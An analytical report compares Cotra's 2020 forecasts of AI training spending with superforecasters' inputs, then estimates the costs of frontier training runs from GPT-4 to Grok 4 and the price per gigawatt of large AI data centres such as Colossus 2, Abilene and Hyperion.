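The tournament had no question about how much computation a transformative model would need, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for that. She also ran the model with the most aggressive and most conservative ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges. For spending on the largest training run, the aggressive end was $70 million with a doubling time of 6.7 years, and the conservative end was $10 million with a doubling time of 11.2 years.

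| Inputs | Median date | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | about 2050 | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | about 2065 | 6% | 32% | 71% |
| Superforecasters, median | about 2090 | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | after 2100 | 1% | 7% | 31% |

The ceiling does not affect the tournament results. At the median inputs, the largest run costs about $300 million in 2050 and $17 billion in 2100, when 1% of US GDP would be more than $2 trillion in the model. Spending would not reach the ceiling until late in the 22nd century.

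Hadshar identifies the doubling time of spending as the biggest single cause of the difference from Cotra's results. The simple calculation is consistent with this, provided it includes a limit on algorithmic progress. With the hundredfold limit, the three sets of superforecaster inputs give 2066, 2091 and a date well after 2100, very close to the full model's results. Without a limit, the median inputs give about 2060, because the fast algorithmic progress that the superforecasters predict then continues indefinitely.

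In the version with the limit, replacing only Cotra's spending figures moves the date from 2052 to about 2073, and replacing only her hardware figures moves it to about 2064. Faster algorithmic progress has no effect, because it reaches the same limit before 2052 either way. Replacing both the spending and hardware figures delays the date by more than the sum of their separate effects, because when one grows more slowly, it takes longer to make up for the shortfall in the other.

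Spending affects the arrival date almost entirely through its growth rate. If spending starts at $35 million but keeps Cotra's two-year doubling, the 2052 date slips by only about six months, because spending has nearly reached the ceiling by then. If it starts at $1 billion but doubles every 8.4 years, the date slips by eleven years.

That growth rate is a weak point of the exercise because Hadshar inferred it from the forecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050. Their median for 2030 was $100 million, but steady growth from $35 million at the inferred rate gives $57 million. They expected spending to double about every four years until 2030 and about every thirteen years after that.

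With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median in a survey at the end of the tournament was 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as an increase of more than 15% in world output within a year, which partly explains the difference. Hadshar also thought the forecasters' comments suggested that many of them would have rejected the model's basic assumptions.

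### Whose inputs were better

By 2023, the largest known training run had already cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024, even though they made their forecasts two years after Cotra. It had still cost less than a tenth of the $1 billion that Cotra expected in 2025, a figure she became less confident in after technology shares fell in 2022. Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated how many FLOP a dollar would buy, but Hadshar found that Cotra's revised estimate was closer and that the actual value was outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

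Cotra worked backwards from what large companies could afford, while many superforecasters multiplied the current cost of a run by a modest factor. Some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, or that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Part of the gap on hardware arises because the superforecasters were asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get.

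Hadshar separately published a personal assessment, in which she expected Cotra's estimates to be more accurate on four of the five inputs and the tournament's to be more accurate on algorithmic progress. She disclosed that she worked with the institute that had run the tournament. She guessed that the largest run of 2025 would cost $650 million, midway between Cotra's main and conservative figures, and that spending would then double every three years. She shortened Cotra's halving times for algorithms by 35%, which makes progress about 50% faster, and thought 1% of GDP was closer to an upper limit on spending than to a median.

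With these inputs, the model gives a 53% probability that training a transformative model will be affordable by 2050, slightly higher than with Cotra's. A reader objected that the exercise left out the most influential input, and said that changing only the requirement distribution to one he found reasonable gave a median of about 2030. Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective and affected the result more, but replied that for anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, the difference between 2050 and 2090 is substantial. Under Hadshar's spending figures, the largest run would not reach 1% of GDP until about 2054, after the model's median date.

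## Cost estimates for the largest training runs, 2023 to 2026

The most expensive training run with a detailed public estimate produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost about $490 million. Adjusted for inflation, that is about 40% of what Cotra forecast for the largest run of 2025 and about 1/630 of that year's spending ceiling.

AI labs rarely disclose what a final training run costs, so almost all estimates come from outside researchers. No public estimate exists for the closed flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026. Only the companies' total spending on computation gives some idea of what those runs could have cost.

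### How outsiders price a training run

The simplest method treats the run as a rental bill:

Cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI used this method for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The number of chips comes from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another analyst's estimate. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024. The price is the usual cloud rate for an H100, the Nvidia chip in that cluster. Epoch AI gives a low and a high value for each input, and the middle column here is the geometric mean of the two:

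| Input | Low (10th percentile) | Middle | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |

The middle values give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million and the three high values $1.19 billion, but the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent and log-normal, there is an 80% chance that the true cost is between about $205 million and $750 million, which is nearly a factor of two either way even for a well-studied run.

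When nobody knows the size of the cluster, researchers can start from the amount of computation instead. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections, and a price of $1.50–3.00 an hour. At the middle of those ranges, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $26 million, with an 80% range of about $15–45 million.

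A dollar then buys about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, which is what Cotra assumed in 2020 for 2025. The same dollar would buy more than four times as much if the chips ran at their rated speed, so estimates of FLOP per dollar can differ widely depending on whether they account for utilisation.

Cost estimates based on training computation are not always independent of the developer's own cost figures. Epoch AI estimated the computation used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's comment that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", so converting that estimate back into dollars would only return Anthropic's figure.

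OpenAI's total spending offers a rough check on the price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, capacity averaged about 900,000 H100s in 2025, and renting that many for a year at $2 an hour would cost about $16 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computation for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies that it budgeted about $17 billion for 2025. The two results are close, although Epoch AI's capacity figures have wide error ranges.

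### Costs up to GPT-4 and the projected billion-dollar run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete study of earlier costs. It covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

Their preferred method is to charge a run for the value that its hardware loses while the run is using it. They assume that chips become cheaper for the same performance by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth 72% of its purchase price after one year. A run then pays for its share of that loss, plus electricity:

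Hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

The figure 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the annual depreciation rate (0.14 × ln 10). By this method, the two most expensive training runs that had been announced were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times as much as the run.

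Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates, which gave results about twice as high on average. They think these results overstate the cost for companies that own their chips or negotiate private contracts. But Cotra measured computation by its rental price, so the cloud figures are closer to what her spending schedule describes. If the average ratio applies to GPT-4, its final run cost about $80 million by her measure.

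Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a higher figure for GPT-4, "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024). He did not explain what it included. It could cover only the final run at a high rental price, or also include experiments and staff.

The growth rate depends less on the method. From 2016, costs rose by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) when estimated by depreciation and 2.5 when estimated by rental price, doubling about every nine months. The factor is about 3 without Google's own chips, which are hard to price because the company does not sell them. Extending the 2.4 trend from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 gives a $1 billion run by the start of 2027.

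Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected much faster growth. Fortune reports that in August 2023 he predicted models costing more than $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion by 2025. Anthropic could not have paid for a $10 billion run in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company's optimistic projection in December 2025 was for revenue of $4.5 billion and an operating loss of $5.2 billion before depreciation, which implies total company costs of about $9.7 billion.

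### The runs of 2025

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's statements about its predecessor, Grok 3, and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. At $1.90–2.20 per H100-hour, the median cost estimate is $490 million. A second estimate, based on chip depreciation and the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, has the same median.

The agreement between the two calculations supports the price per hour, but both use the same figure of 246 million hours. That figure is the least certain part of the estimate because xAI's public statements were often vague. If xAI used half as many hours, both methods would give half the cost.

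GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT model had used far more than the one before it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of initial training to continue the pattern. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run that size would have cost about $2.6 billion, and Cotra's forecast for 2025 would have been too low.

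OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from post-training, which then improves its behaviour and skills. In the autumn of 2024, new post-training methods began to produce "reasoning" models. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can cut the pre-training needed for the same performance about tenfold. In its illustration, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million.

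OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and more training data of the right kind. OpenAI also faced strong competition from Anthropic in coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which OpenAI would have seen as a disaster.

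In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training computation. The models with the most computation were not always the best, so labs had less reason to spend a billion dollars on a single run.

### Was $1 billion in 2025 a good forecast?

The schedule in this table is in the dollars of each release year. Cotra gave no figure for 2023, so the 2023 value is interpolated between her figures of $80 million for the end of 2021 and $1 billion for 2025.

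| Model and release year | Estimated final run | Cotra's schedule | Run as share of US GDP | Ceiling ÷ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | $40 million | about $330 million | 0.00014% | 7,000 |
| Gemini Ultra, 2023 | $30 million | about $330 million | 0.00011% | 9,300 |
| GPT-4.5, 2025 | $400 million | $1.25 billion | 0.0013% | 770 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | $490 million | $1.25 billion | 0.0016% | 630 |
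| GPT-5, 2025 | no dollar estimate; less computation than GPT-4.5 | $1.25 billion | – | – |
| Closed flagship models, 2026 | no public estimate | $1.8 billion | – | – |

On this evidence, Cotra's forecast for 2025 was too high by a factor of about two and a half. At the growth rate she expected before 2025, that puts spending a little over a year behind her forecast. If the estimate for Grok 4 has the same relative error as the one for GPT-4.5, the top of its range is about $940 million, still below her forecast. Her conservative figure of $300 million, or about $375 million in 2025 dollars, was closer to the estimated cost.

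An error of a factor of two and a half is small for a forecast made in 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, and Fortune reports that the cloud provider Lambda estimated the model had cost over $4.6 million to train. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million. OpenAI spent more than ten times that amount training GPT-4.5 in 2024.

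Cotra was forecasting the cost of the largest training run anywhere, and a company might have carried out a larger run than the public ones without releasing the result. OpenAI alone spent about $9 billion on research and training compute in 2025, according to projections cited by Epoch AI, so it could have afforded an undisclosed $1 billion run. The public estimates cover only released models, so they give a lower bound on the cost of the largest run.

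The 2025 ceiling of $309 billion is 9.3 doublings above the cost of Grok 4. If training costs doubled every two years and the ceiling rose with an economy growing 3% a year, costs would reach the ceiling in about twenty years, in late 2045. At the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year, they would reach it in less than eight years, in early 2033, but only if companies could keep finding the money and the chips.

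### From the final run to the whole project

The 1% ceiling fits Cotra's project budget only if a whole project costs five times its final run. Estimates for GPT-4 are consistent with that ratio. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to develop the model, including for experiments and failed attempts, cost $90 million, compared with $40 million for the final run and its electricity. Across the four models they studied in detail, hardware made up 47–64% of the full development cost, and research staff, including equity, made up 29–49%. If GPT-4's hardware share was in that range, the project cost $140–190 million, or 3.5 to 4.8 times the final run.

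OpenAI's accounts for 2024 give a much higher ratio. Epoch AI's breakdown, with the individual amounts as Aigazine, an online magazine, reports them, is:

| OpenAI's spending on computation, 2024 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Final runs of other released models | 0.08 | 1% |
| Experiments, basic research and unreleased models | 4.5 | 66% |
| Serving users | 1.8 | 27% |

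Total research and development computation cost about $5 billion, ten times the cost of all the final runs combined and more than twelve times the cost of the GPT-4.5 run. Including salaries would raise both ratios.

The $5 billion total depends on how one interprets OpenAI's figures. OpenAI told investors in September 2024 that it would spend $3 billion on training and $1 billion on "research compute amortization" that year. Epoch AI interpreted the $1 billion as one year's share of a cost spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and the ratio nearly 15. Counting only the $1 billion gives a total of $4 billion and a ratio of about 8, so the ratio is above five in all three cases.

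Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which published accounts when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026:

| Company | R&D computation | Final runs as share | R&D ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

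A company that follows the leaders can learn from them which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that explanation but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12% without it.

These ratios cover whole companies, while Cotra's factor of five covers one project. Some of OpenAI's 2024 experiments were for other products or later models, so attributing them all to GPT-4.5 overstates its cost. Cotra's range for the ratio was two to ten. OpenAI's company-wide figure is at or just above the top of that range, and the GPT-4 figure is near the middle.

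OpenAI had more than twenty times the R&D computation of either Chinese company and still used a smaller share of it on final runs, so there is no sign yet that experiments' share of computation falls with scale, though three companies are too few to settle it. A lab aiming at a single transformative model might still be able to expand its experiments more slowly than its final run, by testing ideas on small models and then committing most of its money to the large one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list how labs divide their R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and other uses of AI models as one of the biggest unknowns in the field.

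If a project actually costs ten times as much as its final training run, the same project budget leaves 0.5% of GDP (about $160 billion in 2026) for that run, rather than 1%. In the simple version of the 2020 model, this lower limit delays the arrival of far-future systems by a little over a year.

### What company totals imply for 2026

Epoch AI's database of models shows no large jump in training costs in 2026, though it covers only models whose costs outsiders can estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in that database up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4, which implies roughly $400 million in 2023 dollars. The trend that Cottier and colleagues found would have reached about $740 million by then. The known runs are therefore about eight months behind the trend, and a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 would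 require a larger jump than the trend implied.

The models missing from these estimates may well be the most expensive ones. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5, because the gains from scaling post-training alone could not last much longer than a year. OpenAI has not published a figure that would confirm this.

OpenAI's $50 billion commitment allows a rough calculation. The company divided its computation about equally between R&D and serving users in 2025. If it does the same in 2026, R&D receives $25 billion, and the cost of the largest final run depends on its share of that:

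| Share of R&D computation in the largest run | Cost | Share of the spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (a $400 million run out of $9 billion, as an upper guess for GPT-5) | $1.1 billion | 0.3% |
| 8% (GPT-4.5 in 2024) | $2.0 billion | 0.6% |
| 22.6% (all of MiniMax's final runs) | $5.7 billion | 1.7% |
| 100% | $25 billion | 8% |

The estimates in the first three rows are six to eight doublings below the ceiling. They range from below to above the $1.8 billion that Cotra's schedule gives for 2026, so it is unclear from this evidence whether spending is now ahead of her forecast or behind it.

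The distance to the ceiling is much more certain. Even if OpenAI spent the whole $50 billion on one run, leaving nothing for serving users or running experiments, it would reach only 15% of the ceiling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. Google DeepMind had at most about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting that many H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $45 billion, though DeepMind has probably added capacity since.

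### What counts as one run

Cotra's unit, the cost of a single final run, was easier to identify when labs spent about a hundred times as much on pre-training as on post-training, because leaving out post-training changed the total by only about 1%. TBPN Digest (2025), a technology news summary, reports that xAI used as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. If the two stages cost the same, counting only pre-training would reduce Grok 4's cost from $490 million to $245 million.

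A FLOP of reinforcement learning also costs more than a FLOP of pre-training, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put utilisation during this stage at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At the middle of those ranges, each FLOP costs two to seven times as much as in pre-training. Cost estimates based on FLOP counts will make recent models look cheaper than they were if they ignore this difference. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) convert OpenAI's R&D spending from dollars into FLOP in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and acknowledge that they had to guess the chips, utilisation rates and prices.

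Labs also train several models from the same base. Suppose a company spends $400 million on a base model, then does four rounds of post-training at $100 million each and releases a new version after each round. The largest single computation costs $400 million, the last round costs $100 million, and the total cost of the final version is $800 million. To avoid counting the base twice, Epoch AI counts only the additional training for OpenAI's reasoning models, at 1–30% of the base model's computation. This is sensible for adding up a company's spending, but it understates the cost of producing the latest model.

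The full $800 million is the best figure to compare with the spending ceiling, because the 2020 model estimates how much training a transformative system needs, whether or not it takes place all at once. Data generated by other models make even that total uncertain, because when a large model generates training examples for a smaller one, part of the large model's training cost arguably counts toward the smaller one's too. Amodei said that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

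None of these choices brings current spending close to 1% of GDP. OpenAI's total R&D compute from 2024 to 2026, including every experiment and abandoned model, comes to about $39 billion if half of the 2026 commitment goes to R&D. That would be 12% of the ceiling if it were the cost of one continuous run.

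## Data-centre records: what a gigawatt-scale cluster costs

The largest AI data centre now running, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, cost about $47 billion to build and equip. If the site lasts five years, a three-month training run using all of it would account for about $2.4 billion of that cost, or 0.7% of the spending ceiling. A three-month run at the ceiling would need nearly 140 sites of that size.

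These figures start from the site's power capacity, because outsiders can estimate power far more easily than they can learn what a company paid for its chips.

### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), and describes how fast a site can draw electricity. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

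Companies and analysts quote at least four different power figures for the same site. The ratios in Epoch AI's *Methodology* give these values for a site with 1 GW of IT power:

| What the figure covers | Power |
|---|---|
| AI chips alone | 0.57 GW |
| Complete servers, with ordinary processors, memory and internal connections | 0.88 GW |
| All computing equipment, including the switches between servers (IT power) | 1 GW |
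| The whole facility, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 1.2–1.4 GW |

SpaceX's stock-market filing appears to include only server power for Colossus 2, so Epoch AI converts the site's 830 MW into 946 MW of IT power. Capacities here are IT power unless stated otherwise.

Power is also a poor measure of computing capacity. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a quarter more power than OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, but a fifth less computing capacity, because its Amazon chips perform less computation per watt than Abilene's newer Nvidia chips.

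### Sizing a site from outside

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a site's cooling equipment gives away roughly how much power its computers use. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimates what each unit can remove from its size and type, and calculates

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers with two large fans each. Epoch AI's model gives them a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implies.

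Air-quality permits are a second way to estimate a data centre's power capacity, because they often list the number and size of its backup diesel generators. When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can multiply that number by the power each chip needs, a method it considers more reliable than counting fans.

Six sources put Abilene's total facility power at 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six of the eight buildings supplied 618 MW. Epoch AI then lowered its estimate for the finished site by 2%, from 843 to 824 MW, according to *AI data centers updates*, its log of database changes.

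Other estimates are less certain. Epoch AI expects 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1 GW probably has between 0.7 and 1.4 GW. In tests, the cooling model's results were 77–118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, which makes the test easier to pass. Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a building at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling equipment, so the New Carlisle estimate is based on permits, chip data and outside reporting.

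Outsiders can't fully repeat Epoch AI's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. A rival model from the research firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying customers.

### The price of a gigawatt

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the building, land and electrical works. It applies this rate to every site, whichever chips the site uses, so an error in its estimate of a site's power causes a proportional error in its estimate of the cost.

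The brokerage Bernstein built up its own estimate of $35 billion from the parts of an Nvidia system, as *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports:

| Part | Share of cost | $ billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% | 13.7 |
| Networking | 13% | 4.6 |
| Ordinary processors | 3% | 1.1 |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | 0.4–0.5 |
| Power and cooling equipment | close to a third | about 11.5 |
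| Building, land and other items (the remainder) | about 11% | about 4 |

Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29% of the total cost, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein estimates that companies using custom chips with lower profit margins save about 19% of the total cost.

The two estimates are closer when both are expressed per gigawatt of total facility power. Bernstein's later calculations assume that server racks use 78% of a site's power, so its gigawatt covers the whole facility. On that basis, Epoch AI's figure is about $30 billion, including $20.5 billion for computing equipment. Bernstein's 2025 figure for computing equipment is almost the same, at $20.2 billion. The estimates differ mainly on the physical site, which costs $9.5 billion in Epoch AI's model and $14.8 billion in Bernstein's. On-site power generation might explain some of this gap, since Bernstein includes generators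 and turbines worth about 6% of the total.

| Estimate | $ billion per GW of facility power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | about 30 | any |
| Bernstein, autumn 2025 | 35 | Nvidia Blackwell |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | 40.5 | Nvidia Blackwell |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | 47.3 | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | 34.6–39.5 | from OpenAI's own chip to Vera Rubin |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | 50 (type of gigawatt not stated) | not stated |

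Memory prices explain much of the change in Bernstein's figures. In June, Bernstein priced a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips at $9.1 million, including $3.2 million for memory and storage, according to 卜's Chinese-language article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. The memory and storage would have cost about $2 million at earlier memory prices. By October, Bernstein had changed its assumptions about memory prices and storage and cut its estimate to $7.52 million per rack, as 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports. At about 3,557 racks per gigawatt, the cheaper rack accounts for $5.6 billion of the $7.8 billion reduction in Bernstein's figures.

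Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the highest figure, $50 billion, which according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote* includes land, power, the building and all the equipment. Nvidia had already quoted $50–60 billion in 2025, when Bernstein suspected that the company was thinking of future, more expensive chips. The chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn has also quoted $47 billion, but 董's *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元，每年电力成本13亿美元* reports that he used 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. These are Bernstein's June numbers, so his figure adds no independent support.

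### Four large sites, running and planned

The costs below are Epoch AI's, except the November cost of Colossus 2, which is calculated by applying the same rate to its larger capacity. The shares use US GDP of $32.5 trillion.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Running (MW) | Cost ($ billion) | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 | 35.8 | 0.11% |
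| Colossus 2, end of November 2026 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | about 47 | 0.15% |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 39.3 | 0.12% |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 31.2 | 0.10% |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | 0 | – | – |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 2. The site grew from nothing to 946 MW in about sixteen months, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and Epoch AI listed it at 1,246 MW by the end of November. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027, at a total cost of $58 billion, or 0.18% of US GDP. Three companies use the site, so its full capacity does not show the size of any one company's training run.

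Anthropic is the only user of the New Carlisle site. Its co-founder Tom Brown said the company might use all of the site's processing power to build a single system, according to *Amazon’s Constellation of Compute*. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) projects that the site will reach 1,925 MW and a cost of $72.9 billion, or 0.22% of US GDP, by early 2028. The $11 billion project cost given in Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) probably leaves out most of the chips, since at Epoch AI's rates it would not cover even the buildings and electrical works of the full site.

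At Abilene, Oracle has confirmed only the 618 MW in the first six buildings, worth $23.4 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) infers from the pace of earlier construction that the last two buildings opened around the start of November. The cost estimates may also be too low. TechSpot reports that Oracle committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips for Abilene and that two other companies raised $15 billion for the buildout. If those sums don't overlap, the site costs $55 billion, three-quarters more than Epoch AI's estimate. That would still be only 0.17% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to enlarge the site from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of facility power but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere.

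The gap between announced plans and firm evidence is widest at Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana. Meta has committed more than $50 billion and plans 5 GW of IT capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* gives a projected cost of more than $200 billion (0.6% of US GDP), which is close to what 5 GW would cost at Epoch AI's rate. None of the site is running yet, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) finds firm evidence only for a first phase of 1,632 MW, costing $61.8 billion (0.19% of GDP) and due in early 2028. The largest site in Epoch AI's projections is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW in 2028, which would cost $86 billion (0.26% of GDP) at the same rate.

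The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks, some of them outside the US, have a combined capacity of 15.7 GW. At the standard rate, they would cost about $600 billion, or 1.8% of one year's US GDP, though many owners share that cost over several years.

### Sites outside the United States

The choice of which country's GDP to use matters far more for a site in a small economy. Epoch AI lists DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, at 473 MW, which implies a cost of about $18 billion. That is about 4% of Malaysia's 2024 GDP of roughly $420 billion, compared with 0.06% of US GDP. Huawei's 170 MW data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion, or 0.03% of China's GDP of roughly $19 trillion.

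Cotra's ceiling is a share of the largest economy's GDP, and Malaysia's national income does not limit what foreign customers can spend there. A project's cost as a share of Malaysia's GDP is a better guide to the strain on the country's electricity supply and building industry.

### From the price of a cluster to the cost of a run

Written as a formula, the method of the invented example above is

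Cost of run = price of cluster × length of run ÷ life of cluster

With a five-year life, a three-month run uses 3 months out of 60, or one twentieth of the price.

| Cluster | Price ($ billion) | Three-month run ($ billion) | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 31.2 | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| New Carlisle | 39.3 | 2.0 | 0.6% |
| Colossus 2, end of November | 47 | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| Hyperion, first phase in 2028 | 61.8 | 3.1 | 1.0% |
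| Hyperion at its full announced size | 200 | 10 | 3% |
| All 99 tracked sites together | 600 | 30 | 9% |

The runs at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 would cost slightly more than the $1.8 billion in Cotra's schedule for 2026. A developer could therefore match the schedule this year, but only by using an entire site of this size to train one model for a quarter. The best-documented runs of 2025 cost $400–490 million.

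Dividing the price by twenty leaves out electricity and the return that investors expect, and it assumes that buildings wear out as fast as chips. These errors nearly cancel. A model by Epoch AI that accounts for all three factors gives an annual cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $2.1 billion for three months, compared with $1.9 billion by the simple method. The life of the hardware matters more, because the annual cost is $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

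The cost is higher at rental prices, the measure Cotra uses. Renting all of Colossus 2 for three months would cost $6.5 billion, or 2% of the ceiling, at $2 an hour for the equivalent of one H100. This estimate is probably too high, since newer chips provide the same computation more cheaply than an H100.

Charging the whole price of Colossus 2 to one training run would bring that run's cost to 14% of the spending ceiling. But this would make sense only if the machines had no value afterwards, and three companies already share the site.

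By the same arithmetic, a megaproject's largest training run would cost well below the ceiling. Epoch AI estimated what a national AI project could do with $244 billion a year for three years, an annual budget equal to the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP. The project would end with a 100-day training run. If the equipment lasts five years, that run would account for about $40 billion (0.13% of GDP) of the $732 billion total.

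### The cluster that a run at the ceiling would need

Working backwards from $325 billion gives the size of the cluster, which depends heavily on how long the run lasts:

| Length of run | Price of cluster ($ trillion) | Share of US GDP | IT power at $38 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.5 | 20% | 171 GW |
| 6 months | 3.25 | 10% | 86 GW |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 5% | 43 GW |

The same money would buy fewer gigawatts of more expensive equipment. Bernstein's June price for Vera Rubin works out at roughly $61 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, the three-month cluster would shrink to about 107 GW, still more than eighty times the present size of Colossus 2.

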